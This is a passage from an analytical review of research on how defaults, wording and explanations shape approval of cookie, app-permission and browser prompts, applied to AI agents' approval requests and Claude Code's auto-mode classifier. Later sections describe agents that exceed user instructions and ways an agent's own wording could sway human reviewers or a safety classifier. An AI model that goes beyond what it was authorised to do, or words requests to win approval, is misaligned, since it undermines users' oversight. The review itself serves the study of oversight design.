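| Accepting lets the site sell your information | Accept | 5.3% |

People refused a third as often when the site warned that denying cookies would degrade the experience as when it promised that accepting them would improve it. The privacy reasons showed a similar pattern. When the site warned that accepting would let it sell people's information, 4.3% accepted, compared with 8.8% when it promised that denying would prevent this. Both differences were statistically significant, and Ma and Birrell take them as support for prospect theory.

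A simpler explanation for the results in the table is that people may avoid a button with a long, off-putting sentence on it. Fewer people clicked "deny" whenever the extra words were on the "deny" button, even when those words gave a good reason to click it. The design can't rule this explanation out, because each loss message was on the button it was meant to discourage and each gain message was on the button it was meant to promote.

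The numbers are also small. Each banner had about 300 visitors and most ignored it, so 2.6% is around eight people. None of the four reasons got more people to answer than the neutral labels did. The warning about a worse experience, which should have pushed people towards accepting, led to fewer acceptances and fewer refusals than the neutral banner.

In *Analysing the Influence of Loss-Gain Framing on Data Disclosure Behaviour*, Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea on a request that people can't ignore. They asked 848 people in the UK to imagine installing a navigation app, which then requested access to their location, storage or camera. This is closer to an agent's request than a cookie banner is, because the user has chosen the app and wants it to work. Some requests added that declining would "deteriorate your user experience with the app", others added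 that accepting would "enhance" it, and some gave no reason.

| Permission | Warning of a worse experience | No reason given | Promise of a better experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 94% accepted | 96% | 91% |
| Storage | 57% | 43% | 31% |
| Camera | 42% | 37% | 32% |

Only the storage results showed a clear effect. The 26-point gap between the warning and the promise is too large to be chance. The gaps between either message and the plain request are less certain, since neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly everyone accepted the location request, probably because a navigation app obviously needs to know where you are.

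The promise seems to have backfired. People who saw it on the storage request trusted the request less, and this loss of trust accounted for the drop in acceptance. A few said the message had put them off, but fewer than 1% of all participants mentioned the wording when they explained their decision, so people can be influenced by wording without naming it as a reason.

The type of access the app requested affected acceptance more than the wording of the request. Asking for location instead of the camera raised acceptance by more than 50 points, whichever message the app showed. However, the requests were hypothetical, so no real data was at risk.

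### Three predictions for agents

The evidence is strongest for defaults, if these include whether refusing takes an extra click. The effects are large and appear on real websites as well as in simulations, and the one apparent exception disappears when there is room for people to change their answers. The evidence for granularity is weaker. Both experiments found large effects, and the starting state of the boxes explains why they went in different directions, but one had 40 participants and the other changed the buttons along with the list. The evidence for wording is weakest. Wording produced the largest change in France, but the other results are a mixture of nulls, small counts and effects that appear for one permission and not another.

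All of these experiments counted how many people said yes. None of them mixed harmless requests with harmful ones, so they can predict how often users will approve an agent's requests, but not how often they will refuse the harmful ones. A design that makes users refuse more often could make them refuse mostly harmless requests.

Approvals will probably rise if saying no takes an extra screen, or if the action goes ahead when nobody answers. Making "Yes" more colourful should have little effect where users already approve almost everything. Users who get used to approving under one design will probably keep doing so for a while after the vendor improves it.

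The effect of granularity depends on whether the boxes start ticked. Suppose an agent shows a plan with five actions and a box beside each. If all the boxes start ticked, nearly everyone will approve the whole plan, though they may feel they have checked it. If the boxes start empty and there is no "approve all" button, approvals will fall. They shouldn't fall to almost nothing, as they did on the German website, because a user who wants the agent to send a lease has a reason to tick that box, while a visitor reading a product review has no such reason to accept cookies.

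Renaming "Allow" as "Continue" should change very little, while a button labelled with a consequence the user hadn't considered should lower approvals. In the lease example, "Send my bank details to both" ought to stop more people than "Send". A warning that refusing will spoil the result could raise approvals, mainly when the user can't tell why the agent needs the permission. Many people are ready to believe such a warning. When Utz and colleagues asked visitors what would happen if they declined cookies, 28 of the 94 who answered thought they would lose access to the website.

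## Experiments on phone permissions and repeated warnings

When a phone app requests access to the camera or the user's location, Apple or Google writes the question and the buttons, and the app's developer can add a reason. An AI agent's approval request has a similar split when the host application shows a fixed line such as "This command requires approval" next to a description the model wrote.

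On an iPhone, the developer's reason for requesting a permission appears inside the system's own prompt. Apple reviews it before the app reaches its store and shows developers examples that wouldn't pass. On Android, the developer shows the reason separately, often in a box just before the prompt.

### Whether a reason raises approval

*The Effect of Developer-Specified Explanations for Permission Requests on Smartphone User Behavior* (Tan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) was an early experiment on the reasons apps give in iPhone permission requests. According to *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026), 772 smartphone users answered requests for six kinds of access, including location. They approved more often when the request included a reason, whatever the reason was. If that holds generally, a requester can gain approvals by giving any reason.

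Berke and Johnson, who work at Google, tested the idea again on 2,579 Android users in the United States and found no effect. Participants imagined they had just downloaded a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-hailing app, and answered a location request from each. The wallpaper app is the most informative case because it doesn't need the user's location and participants disagreed about whether to allow the request.

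| Reason in the wallpaper app's request | People who saw it | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 633 | 40.9% |
| To improve the service and the user's experience | 1,314 | 43.8% |
| "Needed for app functionality" | 330 | 43.9% |
| To improve the service and the company's advertising | 302 | 42.1% |

Chance could easily produce differences this small. From these numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of citing service improvement runs from about two points more acceptance to eight points less, so this reason can't have raised acceptance much. Citing advertising didn't clearly lower acceptance. The type of app mattered far more, with 42.9% refusing the wallpaper app, 16.9% the news app and 2.4% the ride-hailing app.

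Most participants probably hadn't read the reasons. Only 829 of them (32%) could identify the reason they had just seen from the ride-hailing app. Berke and Johnson reran the analysis on those 829 and again found no effect, but this check is limited because it used only the answers about the ride-hailing app, and almost everyone had said yes to that app's request.

In *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021), 473 people used interactive mock-ups of 30 apps, which asked for a permission either at launch or when the person reached the relevant feature. Some apps first explained what the permission was for. An explanation multiplied the odds of approval by 2.73, which would raise the 74% approval rate for unexplained requests at launch to about 89%. People approved 92% of requests that came with an explanation at the relevant feature.

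The layout may explain some of the disagreement. Elbitar and colleagues put the explanation in a separate box, while Berke and Johnson added a line, which is easier to skip, to the location prompt. But Tan and colleagues found an effect on iPhones, where the reasons are also inside the prompt. Reasons were new on iPhones at the time, and people may since have learned to ignore them.

The apps differed too. In the 2021 experiment, every explanation named a purpose, such as finding nearby bus stops, and some of the purposes weren't obvious from the app. It is obvious why a ride-hailing app needs a location, and no honest explanation could justify the wallpaper app's request. On their own Android phones, people deny requests with an explanation about half as often as requests without one. But developers who explain their requests may also make more reasonable ones, so that figure can't show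 how much the explanation contributes.

A reason therefore seems most likely to raise approval when people notice it and couldn't have guessed it. This applies to many agent requests, since users often can't tell why an agent is requesting a particular command. The two experiments that compared better and worse reasons also give little evidence that users will spot a bad one, since every kind of reason raised approval in the 2014 experiment and none did in the 2026 experiment.

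*When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason* (Smith and Jain, 2027) appears to report on the same 2,579 people. Smith and Jain found that reasons could improve people's opinion of Android, as long as the reasons didn't mention advertising. They also surveyed 323 app developers. Most supported making reasons compulsory and many expected more approvals as a result, but some worried that other developers would lie.

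### How the developer words it

*The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025) tested 320 reasons for permission requests, built from interchangeable phrases, by showing four to each of 960 people. People were less likely to approve requests that used the polite "We would like access" than those that used the impersonal "permission is needed", with an odds ratio of 0.71. If 70% of people approved a request with the impersonal wording, about 62% would approve it with the polite wording. Naming the feature that needed the permission made people feel slightly better informed, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale.

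Some reasons were about what the app could do with the permission, and others were about what it couldn't do without it. According to CISPA, the German research centre where the three authors work, people often found the second kind more helpful and easier to understand. That fits the navigation-app experiment, in which promising a better experience made people trust the storage request less.

Some of the reasons included a promise that no personal data would leave the phone. One that combined this promise with a "please" and a specific feature did better than a vague "we would like". Because several things changed at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the promise's effect. The promise didn't come from a real app, and participants had no way to check it. An agent could just as easily make a similar promise, such as "this won't affect your other files".

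### Who people think wrote the reason

In the 2021 experiment, Elbitar and colleagues asked participants who they thought had provided the explanation. 57% correctly named the app's developer, but 37% thought it came from the operating system. People who make that mistake can't discount the explanation as coming from someone who wants their approval, though the result doesn't prove that the mistake led to any approvals.

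The same mistake is probably easier to make with an agent. Claude Code shows the model's description in the same box as its own fixed text, and Anthropic makes both the model and the program. Apple can also review a developer's sentence once and reject it, whereas a model writes a new sentence for each request, often seconds before the user reads it.

Developers have more freedom on screens they design themselves. Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel examined 428 screenshots of explanations in Android apps and found that 54% had only one button, which usually led to the permission request. Some screens with two buttons made the positive one more prominent.

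An iPhone app must ask before it tracks the user, but its developer writes the reason shown in Apple's prompt and can show another screen first. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on permission explanations, reports that Mohamed and colleagues found misleading, vague and incentivising language in real tracking alerts. Their finding doesn't show how many more people agree to tracking as a result.

### Requests that look like something familiar

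People can also answer without reading because they have seen a similar box before. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested this in *Trained to accept?*, a field experiment that showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users consented less often when the request was polite or when the button text indicated that the choice was voluntary. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily they accepted it.

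Böhme and Köpsell blame habit. People had clicked through so many licence agreements to install software that they did the same with anything that looked like one. The researchers used response times and visits to the help page to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. They think politeness persuades some people, as social psychologists would expect, but that habit had a larger effect.

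Another possibility is that people take polite wording to mean they can refuse. An experiment 15 years later kept the look of the box the same throughout, and "We would like" again lowered approval, so resemblance to a licence agreement can't explain that result. Both explanations could be true. Either would mean that an agent gets more approvals with a standard permission box that says "approval needed" than with a polite question, even though the user learns nothing more from the box.

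### Browser warnings that people obey

People still heed some warnings despite habit. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used data from Firefox and Chrome on more than 25 million security warnings shown during ordinary browsing. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's.

Users were less careful with certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a website's identity. Firefox users continued past 33% of these warnings and Chrome users past 70%. The two browsers have different users as well as different warnings, so that gap alone can't show how much the design matters.

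Google later tested a redesigned certificate warning in Chrome that used visual cues to promote the safe choice. The redesign raised the share of people who heeded the warning by nearly 30 percentage points in the test, and from 37% to 62% after Google released it to everyone. The effect was much clearer than that of highlighting "Accept" on cookie banners, where most people were already accepting.

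The browser's maker writes the whole warning, the suspicious website can't add to it, and the maker has little to gain if the user continues. These conditions are better than those for most phone permissions, and a host application could recreate them by keeping the model's wording out of its most serious requests. However, continuing isn't always a mistake, because a legitimate site with a badly configured certificate can trigger the same warning. The browser data therefore show how often people obeyed warnings, which only approximates how often they avoided real threats.

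### Warnings that change their appearance

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and eye tracking to measure how people habituated to repeated warnings over five days. Earlier studies had covered only a single session. People habituated much more slowly to "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance from one showing to the next, than to ordinary ones, and this advantage lasted all five days.

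Because a weaker response in a scanner doesn't necessarily lead to a worse decision, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, added a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings when downloading apps. Adherence fell substantially over time, but more slowly for people whose warnings changed. According to Temple University's article on the study, nearly 80% of that group were still behaving safely at the end, compared with 55% of people with static warnings.

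This is some of the best evidence here for agents, because the researchers measured whether people heeded warnings instead of just counting approvals. But the study lasted only three weeks, which is short compared with how long someone might use a coding agent every day, and that person may see far more prompts than the participants did. People reviewing an agent's actions also catch fewer problems as a session goes on. Changing how a prompt looks might slow that decline, but it wouldn't reduce the number of interruptions. If it works, people will presumably spend longer on each one.

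### Browsers that decide whether a website may ask

The other remedy is to ask less often. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) studied people's phone use for a week and found that 80% of participants considered at least one permission request inappropriate. Asking about everything would make those requests hard to notice among harmless ones. The researchers suggested that a new phone should ask more at first, learn from the answers and then ask less.

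Browsers have gone further with notifications, the messages that websites can send after a visitor has left. Firefox lets a site request permission for them only if the user has interacted with the page in the previous five seconds (Harbach, 2024), so the site can't ask as soon as its page loads.

Chrome shows some requests in a quieter form that is easier to ignore. *Shhh...be quiet!* (Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2021), a Google study, found that most users block or ignore notification prompts on every type of website. It then tested the quieter prompt in a randomised experiment with more than 40 million users and 100 million prompts. The quieter prompt reduced unnecessary actions, such as clicking to block a request, by up to 30%, and reduced how often people granted permission by less than 5%.

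According to *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024), Chrome used the quieter version if the site was in the bottom 5% for how often people granted its requests, if the user had refused three prompts in a row within 28 days, or if the user had chosen it in the settings. Other people's refusals could therefore limit how a website asked a first-time visitor for permission.

Harbach and colleagues replaced these rules with a model that runs on the user's device and predicts whether the user will grant a request. On more than 20 million samples, over 99% of the requests it flagged for quieting were flagged correctly, and it flagged 96% of the notification requests that should have been quieted. If some of the users' answers in these samples came after Chrome had already quieted the prompt, the 99% figure overstates the model's accuracy, because people grant fewer requests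 they barely notice. In a survey of 13,100 people from 156 countries, most respondents weren't very uneasy about the quieting, and many found it helpful.

Google has since extended the approach. In October 2025, Android Authority reported in *Chrome's got a new trick to spare you from useless notifications* that Chrome would start withdrawing notification permission from sites a person rarely visits. According to Android Authority, Google announced in July 2026 that Chrome 155 for Android would replace the prominent notification prompt with a smaller one that lets people keep browsing.

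A host application could copy parts of this, for example by restricting an outside tool's requests if most users refuse them, or by stopping a tool from asking again after several refusals. But when someone ignores a quiet prompt in Chrome, the website gets no permission and the person can usually keep reading. An agent may be unable to finish its task without an answer, so its vendor has a reason to settle the question some other way. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to decide, so an action can go ahead without the user seeing a request.

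## Meta-analyses of nudges and defaults

Each cookie or permission experiment covers one kind of request, and a result from Android may not hold on an iPhone. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate the average effect and how much it varies. Researchers convert the results to a common scale and average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

The usual scale for effect sizes is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ. For yes-or-no choices, a common conversion is *d* = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that choose an option. If half of people would say yes to a plain request, a *d* of 0.1 raises the share to 55%, 0.4 to 69% and 0.7 to 82%.

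The average effect in a meta-analysis will be too high if studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. This problem, called publication bias, can arise because journals reject null results or because researchers never write them up.

### The dispute over the average nudge

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled about 450 results from more than 200 studies with over two million participants. They estimated an average effect of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, which would turn an even split into 71% against 29%. They sorted nudges into three groups: information nudges, which reword or highlight facts; structure nudges, which change defaults, effort or the set of options; and assistance nudges, which include reminders and commitments. Structure nudges had the largest average effect, and defaults averaged 0.62. The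 researchers still estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

They also saw signs of publication bias, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The average effect fell to 0.31 when they assumed moderate bias and to 0.03 when they assumed severe bias. They thought the data only partly supported the severe case and still concluded that nudges work, though the effect is probably smaller than their unadjusted average.

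Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They averaged several statistical models of publication bias instead of assuming a level of bias, and gave more weight to the models that predicted the data best. They did this once with all the results and once with only the most precise result from each study.

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected *d* | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
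|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The letter's title fits the information nudges much better than the rest. For information nudges, the full data favoured "no average effect" over "some average effect" by about 34 to 1. For all nudges together, the odds were roughly even in the full data and about 3 to 1 in favour of an effect in the most precise results. The structure group, which includes defaults, showed the same pattern. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied a lot, so some nudges might work even where the average is zero.

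Two more letters appeared alongside theirs. *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022) argued that the average was too high. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) made an exception for a few techniques such as defaults. According to erikgahner.dk's *How effective is nudging?*, Mertens and colleagues then replied to the critics and confirmed that publication bias was present. They had already conceded this in the original paper, so the remaining dispute was over how severe the bias was.

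Other critics thought that neither average was meaningful. In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) objected that the studies were too different to average. One study compared how much people ate on days when a cafeteria served larger or smaller portions, and its *d* was 3.08. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes that number to how the researchers measured eating. Everyone who finished their plate got the same score, which shrank the standard deviation. The effect was about 0.80 when measured by calories in the whole meal. It's also doubtful whether giving people more food is a nudge.

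Replication Index also objects that the corrected average comes from models that assume true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. In the data, 91% of the effects are positive, so when the models centre the curve near zero, they imply a large number of unpublished negative results. A lopsided curve, with many tiny positive effects and a few large ones, would fit the same data without implying these missing results. Replication Index calculates that the positive effects alone average 0.26 under Maier and colleagues' model and 0.44 under another.

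The point about symmetry is valid, but the averages of positive effects are less useful than they look. Any bell curve centred on zero has a positive half, and that half's average rises with the curve's width. Someone rewording a request doesn't know in advance whether the new wording will have a positive or negative effect.

### Trials with a complete record

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, got around the problem of unreported failures by obtaining the records of every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. After exclusions, they had 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. A typical trial changed a letter or email, for example to encourage members of the military to re-enrol in a savings plan.

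In a comparison set of 26 trials from academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' trials, the average was 1.4 points, about a sixth as large but clearly above zero.

Publication bias could produce such a gap because the academic trials were small. In the 2020 version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos report that the median academic nudge was tested on 484 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. By the usual formula, a positive result from such a trial is statistically significant only if it is at least about 4.4 points. If the true effect is 1.4 points, every significant positive result will be at least three times the true effect. The median for the nudge units was 10,006 people, enough to reliably detect effects of 0.8 points.

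Journals did seem to filter results in this way. Papers whose best result fell just above the threshold for significance were more than four times as common as those just below it, while the nudge units' records showed no such jump. The researchers estimated that trials without a significant result had about a 10% chance of being published.

In the published version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication combined with small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often dealt with people in person and changed how the choice was laid out. Academic involvement made little difference, since nudge-unit trials with university researchers had effects as small as those without them.

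An agent's request differs from the nudges in both sets of trials. Someone who gets a letter about a savings plan has to open it, remember it and fill in a form, whereas someone who gets a request from an agent is already looking at the screen and only has to click once. The 1.4-point average could therefore be too low for agents. It also doesn't measure the effect of defaults, because the researchers left out the only trial that changed one.

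### Syntheses from 2025 and 2026

*Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Hu and colleagues (2025) that combined 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average *d* was 0.27. One correction for publication bias gave 0.29, while another, which adjusts for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, gave 0.004. Structure nudges again had a higher average than information nudges (0.40 against 0.23), but this time the difference could easily have been due to chance.

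*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 269 meta-analyses, including ones on financial incentives and training as well as nudges. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. The remaining variation was about twice the corrected average, so many of the true effects would be negative.

Four more years of meta-analyses have not produced an agreed estimate of how large the effect of nudges is. *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the same nudge can work well in one setting and do nothing or backfire in another, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen.

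### How large default effects are

Defaults have held up better. In *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out version, where people got the option unless they declined it, with an opt-in version, where they had to ask for it. The average effect size (*d*) was 0.68, or 0.63 after allowing for results that came from the same study or article. In yes-or-no choices, the share of people who ended up with the option was 27 percentage points higher when it was the default.

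Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were unclear and two were significantly negative. The researchers' check for publication bias suggested that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. Maier and colleagues' stricter correction reduced the estimated effect for the structure group, but they didn't report defaults separately.

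The 27 points measure the distance between two opposite defaults, and a neutral question may be much closer to one than the other. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when not donating was, and 79% when people had to choose. Compared with the neutral question, preselecting "yes" raised agreement by only three points, while preselecting "no" lowered it by 37. If agents' requests work the same way, a vendor might gain very few approvals by preselecting "Yes" but prevent many by preselecting "No".

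*The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments in which defaults towards the desired action helped more when people decided quickly, and made little or no difference when they took longer. Someone who answers an agent's request in two seconds is probably closer to the people who decided quickly.

### Why defaults work, and whether the reasons apply to agents

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why defaults work. People may keep a default because it takes less effort (ease), because they read it as a recommendation (endorsement), or because they feel that they already have the option and would lose it by switching (endowment). Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored higher on endorsement or endowment, although the endowment result weakened under a stricter analysis.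 Ease scores had no detectable relationship with the size of the effect.

That null result is weak evidence against an effect of ease, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Outside experiments, the difficulty can vary greatly. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, then began to require a notarised statement. The cookie experiments did vary effort, and a single extra click had a large effect. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* describes a meta-analysis of healthy eating that also suggests ease matters, since making healthy food easier to reach worked better than labelling it.

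Ease almost certainly influences how users respond to an agent's request, since refusing usually leaves them with an unfinished task. Choosing an option such as "don't ask again" also saves them effort later.

An agent's approval request probably carries a stronger endorsement than a cookie banner does. People use agents partly because they trust them to choose sensible steps, so a request to approve an action the agent has proposed can seem like a recommendation even when no button is preselected. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults have less effect when people distrust whoever set them. Such distrust should protect users from a suspicious outside tool, but only if they can tell that the tool wrote the request.

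Endowment mostly works in the other direction. Before the tenant approves the lease email, the status quo is an unsent email, so any attachment to the status quo should favour refusal. Ongoing permissions are different because a user who opens an app and finds automatic approval already on has something to give up by turning it off.

### How many of 1,000 decisions would change

The table applies each estimate to a hypothetical 1,000 requests, 500 of which users would approve in a comparison version. It uses the conversion above for any estimate given as a *d*.

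| Estimate | Size | Approvals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge units' trials (DellaVigna and Linos) | 1.4 points | 514 | +14 |
| All nudges, corrected (Maier and colleagues) | *d* = 0.04 | 520 | +20 |
| Academic trials (DellaVigna and Linos) | 8.7 points | 587 | +87 |
| All nudges, uncorrected (Mertens and colleagues) | *d* = 0.43 | 708 | +208 |
| Defaults (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | *d* = 0.68 | 814 | +314 |

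For defaults, the comparison version preselects refusal. The changes are net, so in the first row more than 14 people could have changed their minds if some moved in each direction.

The number of approvals a nudge adds depends on the starting approval rate as well as the size of the effect. If users already approved 900 of the 1,000 requests, the corrected average effect for all nudges would add about 12 approvals, and the default effect could add at most the remaining 100.

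Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 requests are for harmful actions, that users approve half of these at baseline, and that framing affects harmful and harmless requests equally. Users would then approve one more harmful action under the small effect of 0.04, and about 16 more under the default effect. But the assumption that framing affects both kinds of request equally is a guess. Conti and colleagues report that a nudge's influence depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours. If so, a preselected "Yes" should raise approval only a little for actions the user recognises as harmful, and more for harmful actions that look like part of the job.

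### What can be applied to agents

The direction of a default effect probably carries over to AI agents' approval requests. If a vendor changes the preselected answer from "No" to "Yes", approvals will probably rise, and probably more among users who answer quickly and trust the agent.

Wording is less predictable. The corrected average for information nudges is zero, which is a reason to doubt that a friendlier sentence will raise approvals by a fixed amount. But that average doesn't show that wording is harmless. An agent's summary can leave out the one fact that would have made a person refuse, which few of the energy bills and nutrition labels covered by the average could do.

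None of the percentages, 1.4, 8.7 or 27, can be assumed to apply to an AI agent's approval requests. Each depends on what people were deciding and how many would have agreed anyway, and the figure for defaults also depends on what the researchers compared the default with. A vendor that wants a figure for its own requests would have to randomise the framing and count the answers separately for actions users should approve and actions they should refuse.

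## Usage records and interviews from people who use agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97% and reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them.

These people were doing their own work and had something to lose, unlike most participants in permission experiments. But the published rates, like those from the cookie experiments, don't separate good approvals from bad ones. Neither post explains how the company calculated the rates, so the rise from 93% to 97% could come from less careful reading, different users, a better model or a different method.

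### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves the rest, for an approval rate of 99%. Someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves all 1,000, including the 10 dangerous ones, and their approval rate is only one percentage point higher.

A rate of 97% is lower than either of theirs. It means 30 refusals, and it doesn't show which requests they were for.

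| Reviewer | Requests approved | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 990 | 10 | 0 |
| Clicks "yes" every time | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches every danger but is overcautious | 970 | 10 | 20 |
| Refuses only harmless commands they don't want | 970 | 0 | 30 |

If *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* is the catch rate (the share of dangerous requests that people refuse) and *f* is the share of harmless requests that people refuse, the approval rate is 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*. When *p* is 1%, raising the catch rate from 0 to 100% lowers the approval rate by one percentage point. Refusing an extra 1% of the harmless requests lowers it by almost as much. So when dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate mostly measures how often people refuse harmless ones.

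Anthropic thinks an approval rate as high as 97% suggests that many users are clicking reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It may well be right, but the rate isn't enough to show this, because a very careful user could also approve 97% of requests if no more than 3% deserved a refusal. Anthropic doesn't report what share did. Its experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence because the researchers knew which request was dangerous.

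### Prompts that users have switched off

The approval rate also covers only the prompts that appeared. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules allow far more than they seem to. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can also delete files or send them to a stranger. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of users with rules,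 about a quarter of all active users did.

62% of users had either turned off all prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure combines two very different choices, since "don't ask again" can cover one harmless kind of command in one repository. A clearer sign is that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, citing an earlier Anthropic study, that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that people give it more autonomy as they gain experience.

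A rule mostly removes prompts that the user would have approved, and bypassing removes the prompts of people who would probably have approved anything. Both should lower the approval rate among the remaining prompts. The share of all Claude Code actions that a user looked at and refused must therefore be well below 3%.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans and commands differ in too many other ways for this gap to show that people review better when a single approval covers more.

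A user can dislike a plan's approach or notice that a step is missing, but a command such as `npm test` leaves little to disagree with. Plans also arrive before the work starts, when the user has just typed an instruction and a rejection wastes very little, while a command prompt interrupts a half-finished task. And a user may reject a plan just to ask for a better one.

The number of steps could produce the gap by itself. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps and rejects any plan that contains one of them. If the objections are independent, the user will reject 39% of 16-step plans, because 1 − 0.97¹⁶ is about 0.39. Real objections probably cluster, but the example shows that a gap of this size could arise even if users review plans no more closely than individual steps. Measuring the effect of granularity would require a randomised comparison of the same actions, shown either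 as one plan or one at a time.

Other records show that developers often object when they disagree with what an agent does. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. They interrupted it in about 4.5% of turns, while it stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3%.

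The developers in *SWE-chat* are early adopters, and a language model did the labelling, so the 46% is approximate. The figure still makes it unlikely that users approve commands because they are generally passive. They seem to wait for the result before objecting. That works for code, where a developer can usually undo a bad edit, but objecting afterwards would be too late for the tenant whose bank details have already gone to the letting agent.

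### The move to automated review

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual subscribers for approval by default. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode. Hall (2026) reported the change that day in *PSA*, an article on the news site 9to5Mac. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on the same plans.

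Newer versions of Claude Code have dropped the restriction to certain plans. Anthropic lists auto mode as the default starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283, though organisations and users can set another.

In auto mode, Claude Code allows some actions without review, such as reading files and editing code inside the project. A classifier model checks the rest. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it would block. After a block, Claude looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

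Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the agent's explanations are removed first. Anthropic removed them so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also found that adding the agent's messages and the tools' results made the classifier worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised. Human reviewers don't have this protection, because their prompts include the model's description of the command.

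Even with the agent's wording removed, the classifier still misjudged how much a user's "yes" covered. In Anthropic's March tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

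#### A default chosen by the vendor

Anthropic made a choice about framing when it changed the starting mode. In Manual mode, a command that needs approval waits until the user says yes. In auto mode, the same command runs without any action from the user unless the classifier blocks it. People can switch back with a keystroke, but the research on defaults suggests many won't, especially when the vendor has told them the new setting is safer.

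People who had already chosen another default might see a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted auto mode. That prompt is also a broad approval request, because answering "yes" changes how Claude Code handles approval in every new session until the user changes the setting again.

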